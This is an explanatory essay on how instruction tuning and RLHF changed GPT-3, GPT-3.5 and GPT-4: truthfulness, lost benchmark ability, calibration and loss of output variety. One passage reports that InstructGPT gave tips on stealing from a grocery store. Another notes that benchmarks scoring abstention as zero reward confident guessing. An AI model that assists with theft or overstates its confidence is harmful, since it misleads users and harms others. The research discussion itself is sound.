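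RLHF also improved truthfulness much more than training on demonstrations did. On TruthfulQA, an automated judge rated 25% of GPT-3's answers as both true and informative, compared with 27% for the supervised model, 75% for PPO and 69% for PPO-ptx. The gain depended on the prompt. When the researchers also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, 85% of the supervised model's answers were true, but only 21% were both true and informative, because it mostly avoided falsehoods by declining to answer. With the same prompt, only 32% of PPO-ptx's answers were both true and informative.

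In tasks such as summarization, where a response should use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT models invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). This comparison includes the effect of the demonstrations, so the improvement can't be attributed to RLHF alone.

Fu and colleagues attributed ChatGPT's long, balanced answers and its refusals to RLHF. The InstructGPT results support the claim about long, balanced answers. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims.

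RLHF doesn't produce refusals by itself. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, InstructGPT offered tips, because OpenAI had told contractors to put helpfulness first when they produced the training data. It also wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, and more toxic text when told to be offensive. If RLHF taught ChatGPT to refuse, OpenAI must have changed what the raters rewarded.

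### The alignment tax

The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. DROP questions require counting or comparing facts in a passage, and in RTE the model judges whether a conclusion follows from a passage. DROP and SQuAD scores are F1, the translation score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and the rest are accuracy in percent.

| Test | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
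|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0 | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | 15 | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| DROP | 0 | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | 4 | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 4 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| French to English | 0 | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | 15 | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
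| RTE | 0 | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| RTE | 15 | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

On DROP, most of the alignment tax appeared after supervised tuning on demonstrations, although people often attribute it to RLHF. With no examples in the prompt, the score fell by almost 12 points after supervised tuning and by less than 3 more after PPO. PPO-ptx scored only 2 points higher than PPO, still 12 below GPT-3.

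PPO caused most of the drop in SQuAD and translation scores, and the pretraining term reversed most of it. On HellaSwag, PPO-ptx scored higher than the original GPT-3. The share of the change attributed to each stage is approximate, because the PPO models didn't start from the supervised model in the table. They started from a similar one trained for only two passes over the demonstrations, with some pretraining data mixed in.

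A stronger drift penalty didn't work as well as the pretraining term. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β to 2, a hundred times the usual value, still didn't fully restore scores on DROP and SQuAD, and it sharply reduced the reward. A likely reason is that the penalty only covers responses to customers' prompts, which are mostly requests for writing, so it does little to preserve other skills.

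The performance loss also grew with longer training. When the researchers doubled the length of RLHF for the small PPO-ptx model, its scores on both tests started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

### Lost ability or a different answer format

One DROP question asks which age group in a city has the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". Suppose a model replies, "The second largest group was 25 to 44." This is correct, but only three of its eight words match. Its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so

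F1 = 2 × 0.375 × 1 / (0.375 + 1) ≈ 0.55.

The model loses almost half the credit when it answers in a sentence. The researchers also discarded everything after the first line break, so a response that began with an introductory line could score zero.

The scores with examples suggest that this explains the loss from supervised tuning. With four solved passages in the prompt, the supervised model scored 35.9 and GPT-3 scored 35.3. The supervised model could evidently still do the task, but needed the examples to give short answers. The PPO model was still 7.5 points behind GPT-3, so it had either lost some ability or become worse at copying the format of the examples.

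Results from Zheng and colleagues show how unreliable DROP is as a measure of ability. They gave davinci, the API's version of GPT-3, three examples and measured an F1 score of 2.5, while OpenAI had measured 35.3 with four. In their tests, tuning appears to have raised the score enormously, from 10.7 for code-davinci-002 to 47.7 for text-davinci-002 and 56.4 for text-davinci-003. The two groups' davinci scores probably differ because they extracted the answer differently. A base model often gives the right answer and then writes another question. OpenAI cut the output at the first line break, which would remove this extra text, but without such a cut the extra text would greatly lower the score.

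Format can't explain the losses on HellaSwag, because the model didn't have to write an answer. OpenAI compared the probabilities it gave to the possible endings. Supervised tuning lowered the score by 3 points without examples in the prompt and by 5 with them, and with about 10,000 questions these losses are too large to be chance. But HellaSwag tests how well a model predicts ordinary text, which the pretraining term in PPO-ptx trains directly, so it is also where one would expect PPO-ptx to do best.

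The translation losses are harder to interpret. A freer translation scores lower because it overlaps less with the reference, even if it is just as good. But PPO still scored 13 points below GPT-3 with 15 examples in the prompt, so some of the loss in quality was probably real.

### RLHF within GPT-3.5

For GPT-3.5, the closest available comparison is between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Zheng and colleagues tested both, along with the base model, on HumanEval and MBPP, which test programming; Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge; and LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

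| Test | Examples in prompt | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 60.2 | 47.3 | 59.4 |
| HumanEval | 0 | 24.2 | 29.3 | 57.6 |
| MBPP | 3 | 67.3 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 29.2 | 28.2 | 38.1 |
| LAMBADA | 1 | 84.9 | 66.0 | 56.2 |
| HellaSwag | 1 | 56.4 | 64.9 | 60.4 |

Text-davinci-003 did much better than text-davinci-002 at mathematics, programming and factual questions, but worse at the two tests of continuing a text. Ye and colleagues found less variation, with the two models about equal on most language-understanding tasks.

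The jump in HumanEval probably overstates the improvement in programming. Code-davinci-002 scored 24.2%, below the 28.8% OpenAI reported for the first Codex, so the prompt or the way its answers were extracted must have lowered its score. On MBPP, where the prompt included three solved problems, text-davinci-003 scored only 10 points above the base model and 7 above text-davinci-002.

The same scores only partly fit Fu and colleagues' guess that mixing in pretraining data restored text-davinci-003's ability to learn from examples. The recovery on GSM8K fits, as do the InstructGPT results, where PPO-ptx did much better than plain PPO when the prompt included examples. The LAMBADA result doesn't fit, because the pretraining term rewards predicting the next word, yet text-davinci-003 scored 10 points lower than text-davinci-002. Either OpenAI used little pretraining data, or text-davinci-003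 was less likely to reply with a single word.

It is unclear how much of this change came from RLHF, because OpenAI may also have changed the supervised model or its data between the two releases. More worked solutions in the demonstrations, like those in Flan-PaLM's tuning data, could alone explain the recovery on GSM8K. But the comparison could also understate RLHF's effect if text-davinci-002 had already learned from the outputs of RLHF models.

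The effect of RLHF can be hard to isolate even when we know which model it was applied to. *FLASK* (2023) compared Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, with StableVicuna-13B, a version of it further trained with RLHF. StableVicuna was better at logical thinking but worse at most other skills. The researchers suspected that the RLHF data was of lower quality than the conversations Vicuna had learned from, which would mean the losses came from the data rather than from RLHF itself.

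### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI made a cleaner comparison in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), giving the multiple-choice sections of 28 exams to the GPT-4 base model and to the same model after RLHF. The prompts contained solved questions with explanations, and each model wrote an explanation before choosing an answer. This format removed most of the base model's disadvantage in understanding the task.

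The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the loss of general ability as

F = C(before) − C(after),

where C is the average score on a set of tests unrelated to the tuning. By this measure, GPT-4's tax was −0.3 points, or effectively zero.

Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average. The RLHF model did better on 13 exams and worse on 15. It gained 13 points on AP Chemistry and lost 13 on AP Microeconomics. Some of these changes must be noise, because the exams are short. On the AMC 12, a mathematics competition with 25 questions, a rise from 20% to 32% means the model got eight right instead of five. Judging from how much the differences vary between exams, the margin of error on the average change is about 2.6 points. RLHF could therefore have lowered the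 average score by 1 or 2 points, but not by a large amount.

This is good evidence that RLHF need not reduce accuracy on exams. But the exams didn't test translation or include questions with short written answers, two of the areas where InstructGPT got worse. OpenAI did give GPT-4 the written sections of some exams, but said it couldn't compare the two models fairly on them because its prompts favoured a model that follows instructions. The next section covers calibration, which can get worse even when accuracy stays the same.

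The result makes a large loss of knowledge in text-davinci-003 less likely but doesn't rule it out, because GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3.5 and OpenAI may have improved its RLHF methods by the time it trained GPT-4.

### Ways to reduce the tax

Outside researchers can use the pretraining term only if they have the pretraining data, and most developers don't release it. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for methods that don't need that data. They worked mainly with OpenLLaMA-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model. After instruction tuning, they repeatedly had the model write several responses to a prompt and trained it on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

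The best remedy was also one of the simplest, which was to average the weights of the model before and after RLHF:

θ_average = (1 − α)θ_before + αθ_after.

With α = 0.5, for example, a weight that RLHF had changed from 0.20 to 0.30 would become 0.25. Lin and colleagues compared this averaging with stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights, and several other methods. All of the methods reduced the alignment tax but also lowered reward, and averaging gave the best trade-off in nearly every case. Averaging also beat replaying pretraining data on two of three benchmarks, even when they replayed four times as much pretraining data as they had RLHF data.

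Averaging the two versions of the model in the layers nearest the input improved both the reward and the test scores. The researchers think these layers contain features useful for many tasks, so combining two versions gives the model more features to use. They then developed a method that chooses a separate α for each part of the network, which further improved the trade-off between reward and test scores.

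These experiments measure the performance lost after instruction tuning, so they leave out any loss from supervised tuning, which accounted for most of InstructGPT's fall in score on DROP.

A developer can also change the reward. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, replaced the reward model with simple formulas and used PPO to train models with 7 billion parameters. When they rewarded length alone, the responses' scores from a strong separate reward model rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then kept falling. Their best formula rewarded long, relevant responses without repetition for open-ended questions, and similarity to a reference answer for questions with a definite answer. This improved preference scores with little loss on other language tasks, which suggests that part of the alignment tax comes from rewarding the same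 style of response everywhere.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still find that tuning, often supervised tuning, makes models worse at some other tasks. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tuned Llama 3.1 8B on long solutions to mathematics problems. Its average mathematics score rose from 20% to 37%, but its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 78% to 33%. Format may again explain some of the drop, since the researchers limited IFEval responses to 4,096 tokens and the model had just learned to write long answers.

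Their remedy, adapted from PPO, stops training from raising a token's probability further once the token is 28% more likely than it was under a recent copy of the model. The copy is updated every few steps, so the model can still change a lot, but only gradually. With this limit, Llama scored 36% on mathematics and 70% on IFEval, keeping nearly all of the gain and avoiding most of the loss.

Zhu and colleagues also tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, an open base model, on responses from a preference dataset. Ordinary supervised tuning sharply lowered scores on tests such as GSM8K and MMLU, while the limited version preserved much more of the model's ability. The limited version was also a better starting point for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. After DPO, it won 20% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test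 of responses to everyday requests, against 13% for the ordinary version.

In some settings, reinforcement learning appears to harm a model's general abilities less than supervised tuning does. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), supervised tuning lowered scores on six tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

This seems to conflict with InstructGPT, where PPO lowered performance on SQuAD and translation more than supervised tuning did. The difference in rewards may explain this. A reward for correct answers in mathematics does little to encourage changes in how the model writes about other subjects, whereas InstructGPT's reward model encouraged a new style on all subjects.

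Preference training doesn't always have this effect either. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six methods to three open models already tuned to follow instructions. They measured the results with MT-Bench, in which another language model scores responses out of 10. PPO changed the average score by at most 0.1 points in each model. ORPO, which combines supervised tuning and preference training in one step, reduced Llama 3.2 3B from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen3 4B from 7.35 to 5.41, but barely changed SmolLM3 3B. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, which may have limited the damage from the other methods. MT-Bench measures the quality of chat responses, so a model could lose accuracy on other tasks without a change in its score.

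Some developers now try to shape a model's behaviour during pretraining instead, which can also lower accuracy. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding text about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data lowered average scores on seven benchmarks by 2 to 4 points. Scores on MMLU and IFEval hardly changed, and most of the drop was on other tests, including some reasoning tests. Some of the models were also trained on their data in a different order, which could account for part of the difference.

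## Did tuning make the models worse at judging their own certainty?

Tuning can make a model's calibration worse without making its answers less accurate. Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions and gives each answer a 90% probability of being right. If it is well calibrated, about 90 answers are right. If only 60 are, it is overconfident, and a doctor who relies on its probabilities will trust too many wrong answers.

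### How researchers measure calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Here is an invented example with 100 answers and three bins:

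| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 40% | 8 | 40% | 0 |
| Middle | 30 | 70% | 18 | 60% | 0.10 |
| High | 50 | 95% | 40 | 80% | 0.15 |

ECE = 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.105.

This model is overconfident by about 10 percentage points on average, and most of the error comes from the answers it is surest of.

The result depends somewhat on how the answers are binned. HELM used ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while other studies use ten bins of equal width. Overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin also cancel out, so wide bins can hide errors.

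A low ECE doesn't mean a model is accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model whose answers are all wrong has a calibration error of zero if it gives each of them 0% confidence. A model that is always right but gives 0% confidence has the worst possible error.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities or by asking it to write a percentage after its answer. On a multiple-choice question, if the model gives the letter "B" a probability of 0.8, its confidence in B is 80%. A written percentage is more text for the model to predict, so it needn't match the probability of the answer. When the token probabilities aren't available, researchers can estimate them by asking the same question many times. If 15 of 20 responses give the same answer, the estimate is 75%.

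### Results for GPT-3.5

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* reports an ECE of 0.286 for text-davinci-002 on HellaSwag, where it was right 81.5% of the time. If the model had been completely certain of every answer, its ECE would have been only 0.185, the share of questions it got wrong. It must therefore have been underconfident on some questions, likely because several endings to a passage can be plausible, so a model may pick the right one while giving it only a modest probability.

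Cohere's largest model in HELM, which the researchers did not count as instruction-tuned, had almost the same accuracy (81.1%) and an even higher ECE (0.341). So poor calibration on this test is not limited to tuned models.

The link between accuracy and calibration also changed from test to test. More accurate models had larger calibration errors on HellaSwag, with a correlation above 0.85, but were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, another test of common sense, with a correlation above 0.8. Most of the models that were best at judging film reviews, a group that included text-davinci-002, were fairly well calibrated on that task. Every model had an ECE of at least 0.40 when detecting toxic comments.

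So a model's ECE on one test is a poor guide to its calibration on another. HELM can't show what FeedME changed either, because it has no scores for code-davinci-002 on these tests.

Tests on medical questions give clearer evidence of overconfidence. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam. They restricted the models to the letters of the options and recorded the probability of the chosen letter. When GPT-3.5 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right only 55% of the time. Its overall accuracy was between 49% and 59%, depending on the exam and the prompt, so its most confident answers were hardly more reliable than the rest.

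At the same level of confidence, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time. OpenAI also used RLHF on GPT-4, so RLHF alone can't explain GPT-3.5's poor result. Part of the difference comes from accuracy. GPT-4 got about 87% of the questions right, so it could be overconfident by at most about 13 points on average, whereas a model that is right half the time could be overconfident by up to 50. Nori and colleagues did not compare GPT-3.5's calibration with its base model's, so their result doesn't show whether tuning caused the problem.

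### GPT-4 before and after tuning

OpenAI published such a comparison in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which has two calibration plots for the same subset of MMLU, one for the base GPT-4 model and one for the model after tuning. The plots cover the probability of every answer option, including those the model did not choose. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the options it gives a 10% chance should be correct.

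The base GPT-4 model's probabilities closely matched how often the options were correct. After tuning, the match was significantly worse, even though RLHF had barely changed the model's average score on exams. RLHF also greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, so a model can become better at avoiding common falsehoods while its probabilities become less reliable.

Nori and colleagues had access to the same base model and found that tuning had made it somewhat less accurate in medicine. On the licensing exam's self-assessment questions, the base model scored about 2 points higher than the released model with five examples in the prompt, and 2 to 6 points higher without examples.

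This is only indirect evidence about GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had a different and more capable base model, and OpenAI withheld the details of its training, so outsiders can't tell whether its tuning resembled that of text-davinci-003. The plots also show the model only before and after tuning. If OpenAI used supervised tuning before RLHF, as it did for InstructGPT, either stage could have made the model worse at judging its own certainty.

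### How rewards sharpen probabilities

Pretraining encourages good calibration because of the way it penalises mistakes. Suppose that A is the right answer to 70% of a certain kind of question and B to the other 30%, and the model has no way to tell the two cases apart. If it gives A the probability q, its average loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The average loss is lowest at q = 0.7, the true frequency. Raising q to 0.99 would increase it from 0.61 to 1.39, because confident mistakes add so much loss. Statisticians call a loss "proper" if its average is lowest at the true frequency.

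A reward for right answers has a different effect. If the model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

This is highest at q = 1, so training pushes the model towards always answering A. The same happens with style. If a reward model scores one opening sentence slightly higher than another, the model gets the most reward by always using the first.

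The drift penalty in InstructGPT's training counteracts this only weakly. With rewards on the scale above and OpenAI's setting of β = 0.02, training to the ideal balance between reward and penalty would multiply the odds of A by e^(0.4/0.02), or almost 500 million, though actual training stops long before that point.

Sharper probabilities don't necessarily make a model sound more certain. InstructGPT, which had learned to hedge, could write that a question has no definite answer while giving that sentence a probability close to 1.

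Benchmarks can encourage guessing in the same way. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero points as a wrong answer. A model that is only 10% sure of its answer therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining, and developers who choose training methods by these scores will tend to favour models that guess confidently.

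### Changing the temperature

If tuning has made a model's probabilities too sharp, flattening them might repair its calibration. The standard way is to change the temperature T:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

A temperature above 1 moves probability from the most likely option to the others without changing how the options rank. If a model gives the four options of a question probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, a temperature of 2.5 changes them to about 68%, 11%, 11% and 11%.

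In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested the calibration of a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. It looked very badly calibrated at first, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several separate tasks. Because the same temperature worked on all of them, the model had apparently kept most of its information about which answers were doubtful, and RLHF had mainly made its probabilities too extreme.

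The researchers called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature can't repair. A single temperature also can't fully correct a model if tuning makes it much more overconfident on some questions than on others. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, therefore trained a method to predict a separate temperature for each token. On three benchmarks, it improved the calibration of RLHF models by 10% to 50% over earlier methods, which suggests that the distortion varies.

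Even a successful correction may not make a model's confidence useful. *BAS* (2026) applied isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence level with the model's accuracy at about that level on questions with known answers. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, this typically cut the models' ECE from between 60% and 90% to a few percent. But a model that is right 5% of the time could get an ECE of zero by giving every answer 5% confidence, which wouldn't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

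### Asking the model how sure it is

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked three tuned models, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, to state their confidence in words or numbers on three sets of questions. The stated confidence was generally better calibrated than probabilities estimated by repeated sampling, and when they also adjusted its temperature, the expected calibration error (ECE) often fell by more than half. They also found that RLHF generally made the token probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model less well calibrated.

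ChatGPT was a GPT-3.5 model, so this is some of the most direct evidence about the series. It suggests that ChatGPT still had information about its own reliability after tuning, and that the sampled probabilities were a poor way to extract it. A change in token probabilities alone therefore overstates what a user loses, if the user asks for a confidence estimate.

Stated confidence is much less reliable on very hard questions. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. In tests by Scale AI, OpenAI's o1 got 8.0% of them right but reported an average confidence of 93%. The later o3 got 20.3% right with an average confidence of 55%. Choosing questions that models get wrong makes any model look more overconfident, but o3's much smaller error shows that o1's overconfidence was not just due to the choice of questions.

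### Which stage does the damage?

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured calibration at each stage of training. Its pretraining tests used Pythia, a family of open models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models and those trained for longer were generally better calibrated. On MMLU, all the Pythia models did only slightly better than guessing, but the larger ones were less confident and so had lower calibration errors.

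The researchers tuned LLaMA-7B to compare two sets of instruction data. Alpaca contains responses written by an OpenAI model, while OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers. They used equal amounts of each, with three passes through the data. They then tested the models on predicting ordinary text, recalling facts and answering MMLU questions.

Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and Alpaca did the most harm. The damage generally grew with each pass through the data. On MMLU, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than the base model after the first pass, perhaps because it had learned the answer format, but its calibration then deteriorated. Training only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, did much less damage.

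Supervised tuning may also have harmed InstructGPT's calibration before RLHF began. After its first pass through the training demonstrations, the model got worse at predicting unseen ones. Overconfidence often causes this, because the loss rises steeply when a model is confident in the wrong token.

Zhu and colleagues then applied PPO to Alpaca, and calibration did not get significantly worse over three passes. They concluded that RLHF might do no further harm to a model already tuned on instructions. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they used LoRA for PPO, which their own results show limits the damage from instruction tuning. Alpaca was also already badly calibrated, so further harm may have been harder to detect.

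*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) also suggests that preference training worsens calibration. It compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised tuning, and one with supervised tuning followed by DPO. The researchers grouped sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The researchers had predicted this because pretraining and supervised tuning both use a proper loss, whereas DPO does not.

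A proper loss doesn't guarantee good calibration, though. It rewards accurate probabilities on the training data, and a small set of demonstrations is very different from an exam. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) gives this difference as a reason for the overconfidence it finds in a range of open models after instruction tuning, whichever dataset their developers used. Ordinary supervised tuning treats the next token of a demonstration as 100% correct. Label smoothing lowers that target, for example to 90%, and spreads the rest over other tokens. In the paper's experiments, this reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy.

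*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after tuning. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the chat format the tuned models were built for added another 2.7 points to the ECE. The format may matter because tuned models tend to trust their own statements. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports an experiment in which they were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The large rise in ECE makes it very likely that tuning harmed calibration, but developers usually combine several methods in their released chat models, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of supervised tuning.

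Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can also increase overconfidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems. Its average confidence rose, and its calibration error on the 2024 AIME increased from 0.312 to 0.362. That competition has only 30 problems, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but one would expect an increase when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

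Both supervised tuning and reward training can therefore harm calibration. The amount of harm from each depends on the data, the length of training and how many weights change. *BaseCal* (2026) reviews earlier work and reaches the same view. It uses signals from the base model to correct the tuned model's confidence. Researchers had access to text-davinci-002's base model for about a year, so they could have tried something similar.

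### Repetitive answers and a mistaken explanation

Sharper probabilities also make a model's answers less varied. When asked repeatedly for a random number from 1 to 10, a model that gives each number a probability of 10% will produce a mixture, but it will usually answer 7 if training has raised that number's probability to 90%. Researchers call a severe loss of variety "mode collapse".

In 2022, the blog post "Mysteries of mode collapse" described this behaviour in text-davinci-002 and attributed it to RLHF. The author later added a correction at the top saying that OpenAI had probably used a "slightly different" method, but left the original argument in place. OpenAI's model index identified the method as FeedME.

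The model did give repetitive answers, but the post inferred their cause from a mistaken belief, common at the time, about how OpenAI had trained it. OpenAI had tuned the model with FeedME, and only a comparison with its base model, code-davinci-002, could have shown whether that tuning caused the repetition.

The correction doesn't show that RLHF is harmless. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety both among responses to the same prompt and across different prompts, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). Other researchers have blamed supervised tuning for the loss of variety in reasoning tasks, and DPO for the loss in storytelling.

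Karouzos and colleagues suspected that the training data mattered as much as the method. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they sampled 16 responses and measured how much these differed in meaning. The Think version learned to reason at length from the outputs of two other models. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources, and RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

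| Version | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93 |

Supervised tuning caused the largest loss of variety in both versions that used it. DPO removed much more variety from the Instruct version than from the Think version, probably because the Think version had little left. The developers had started the Instruct version from the Think model after its supervised stage, so the broader data restored some of the lost variety.

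RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety, but this is weak evidence about RLHF, since the reinforcement learning in these models relied largely on checkable answers rather than human preferences. The effect also differed by task. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct version's variety by 37% of the base model's level, probably because the reward concentrated its answers on one common way of solving each problem.

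Some loss of variety is desirable, because a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer kinds of wrong answer. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct responses, 38% of the loss remained on the programming test MBPP and 83% on the instruction-following test IFEval.

A language model acting as judge preferred the tuned versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the tuned versions' stories were 63% less varied in meaning. The Think version's stories were more alike than the base model's but used more varied wording, so a user who reads one story at a time might see only the improvement.

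These results make FeedME a plausible cause of text-davinci-002's repetitive answers, because it too trained a model on other models' outputs. Selecting only top-rated responses can reduce variety even without a reward model. Suppose 30 of 100 responses to a question are cautious, and raters give full marks to 60% of the cautious responses and 20% of the others. The selected set then has 18 cautious responses and 14 others, which raises the cautious share from 30% to 56%. If a model learns to match that share and the developer repeats the process, the share rises to 79%. RLHF may also have contributed indirectly, if some of the samples came from models trained with it.
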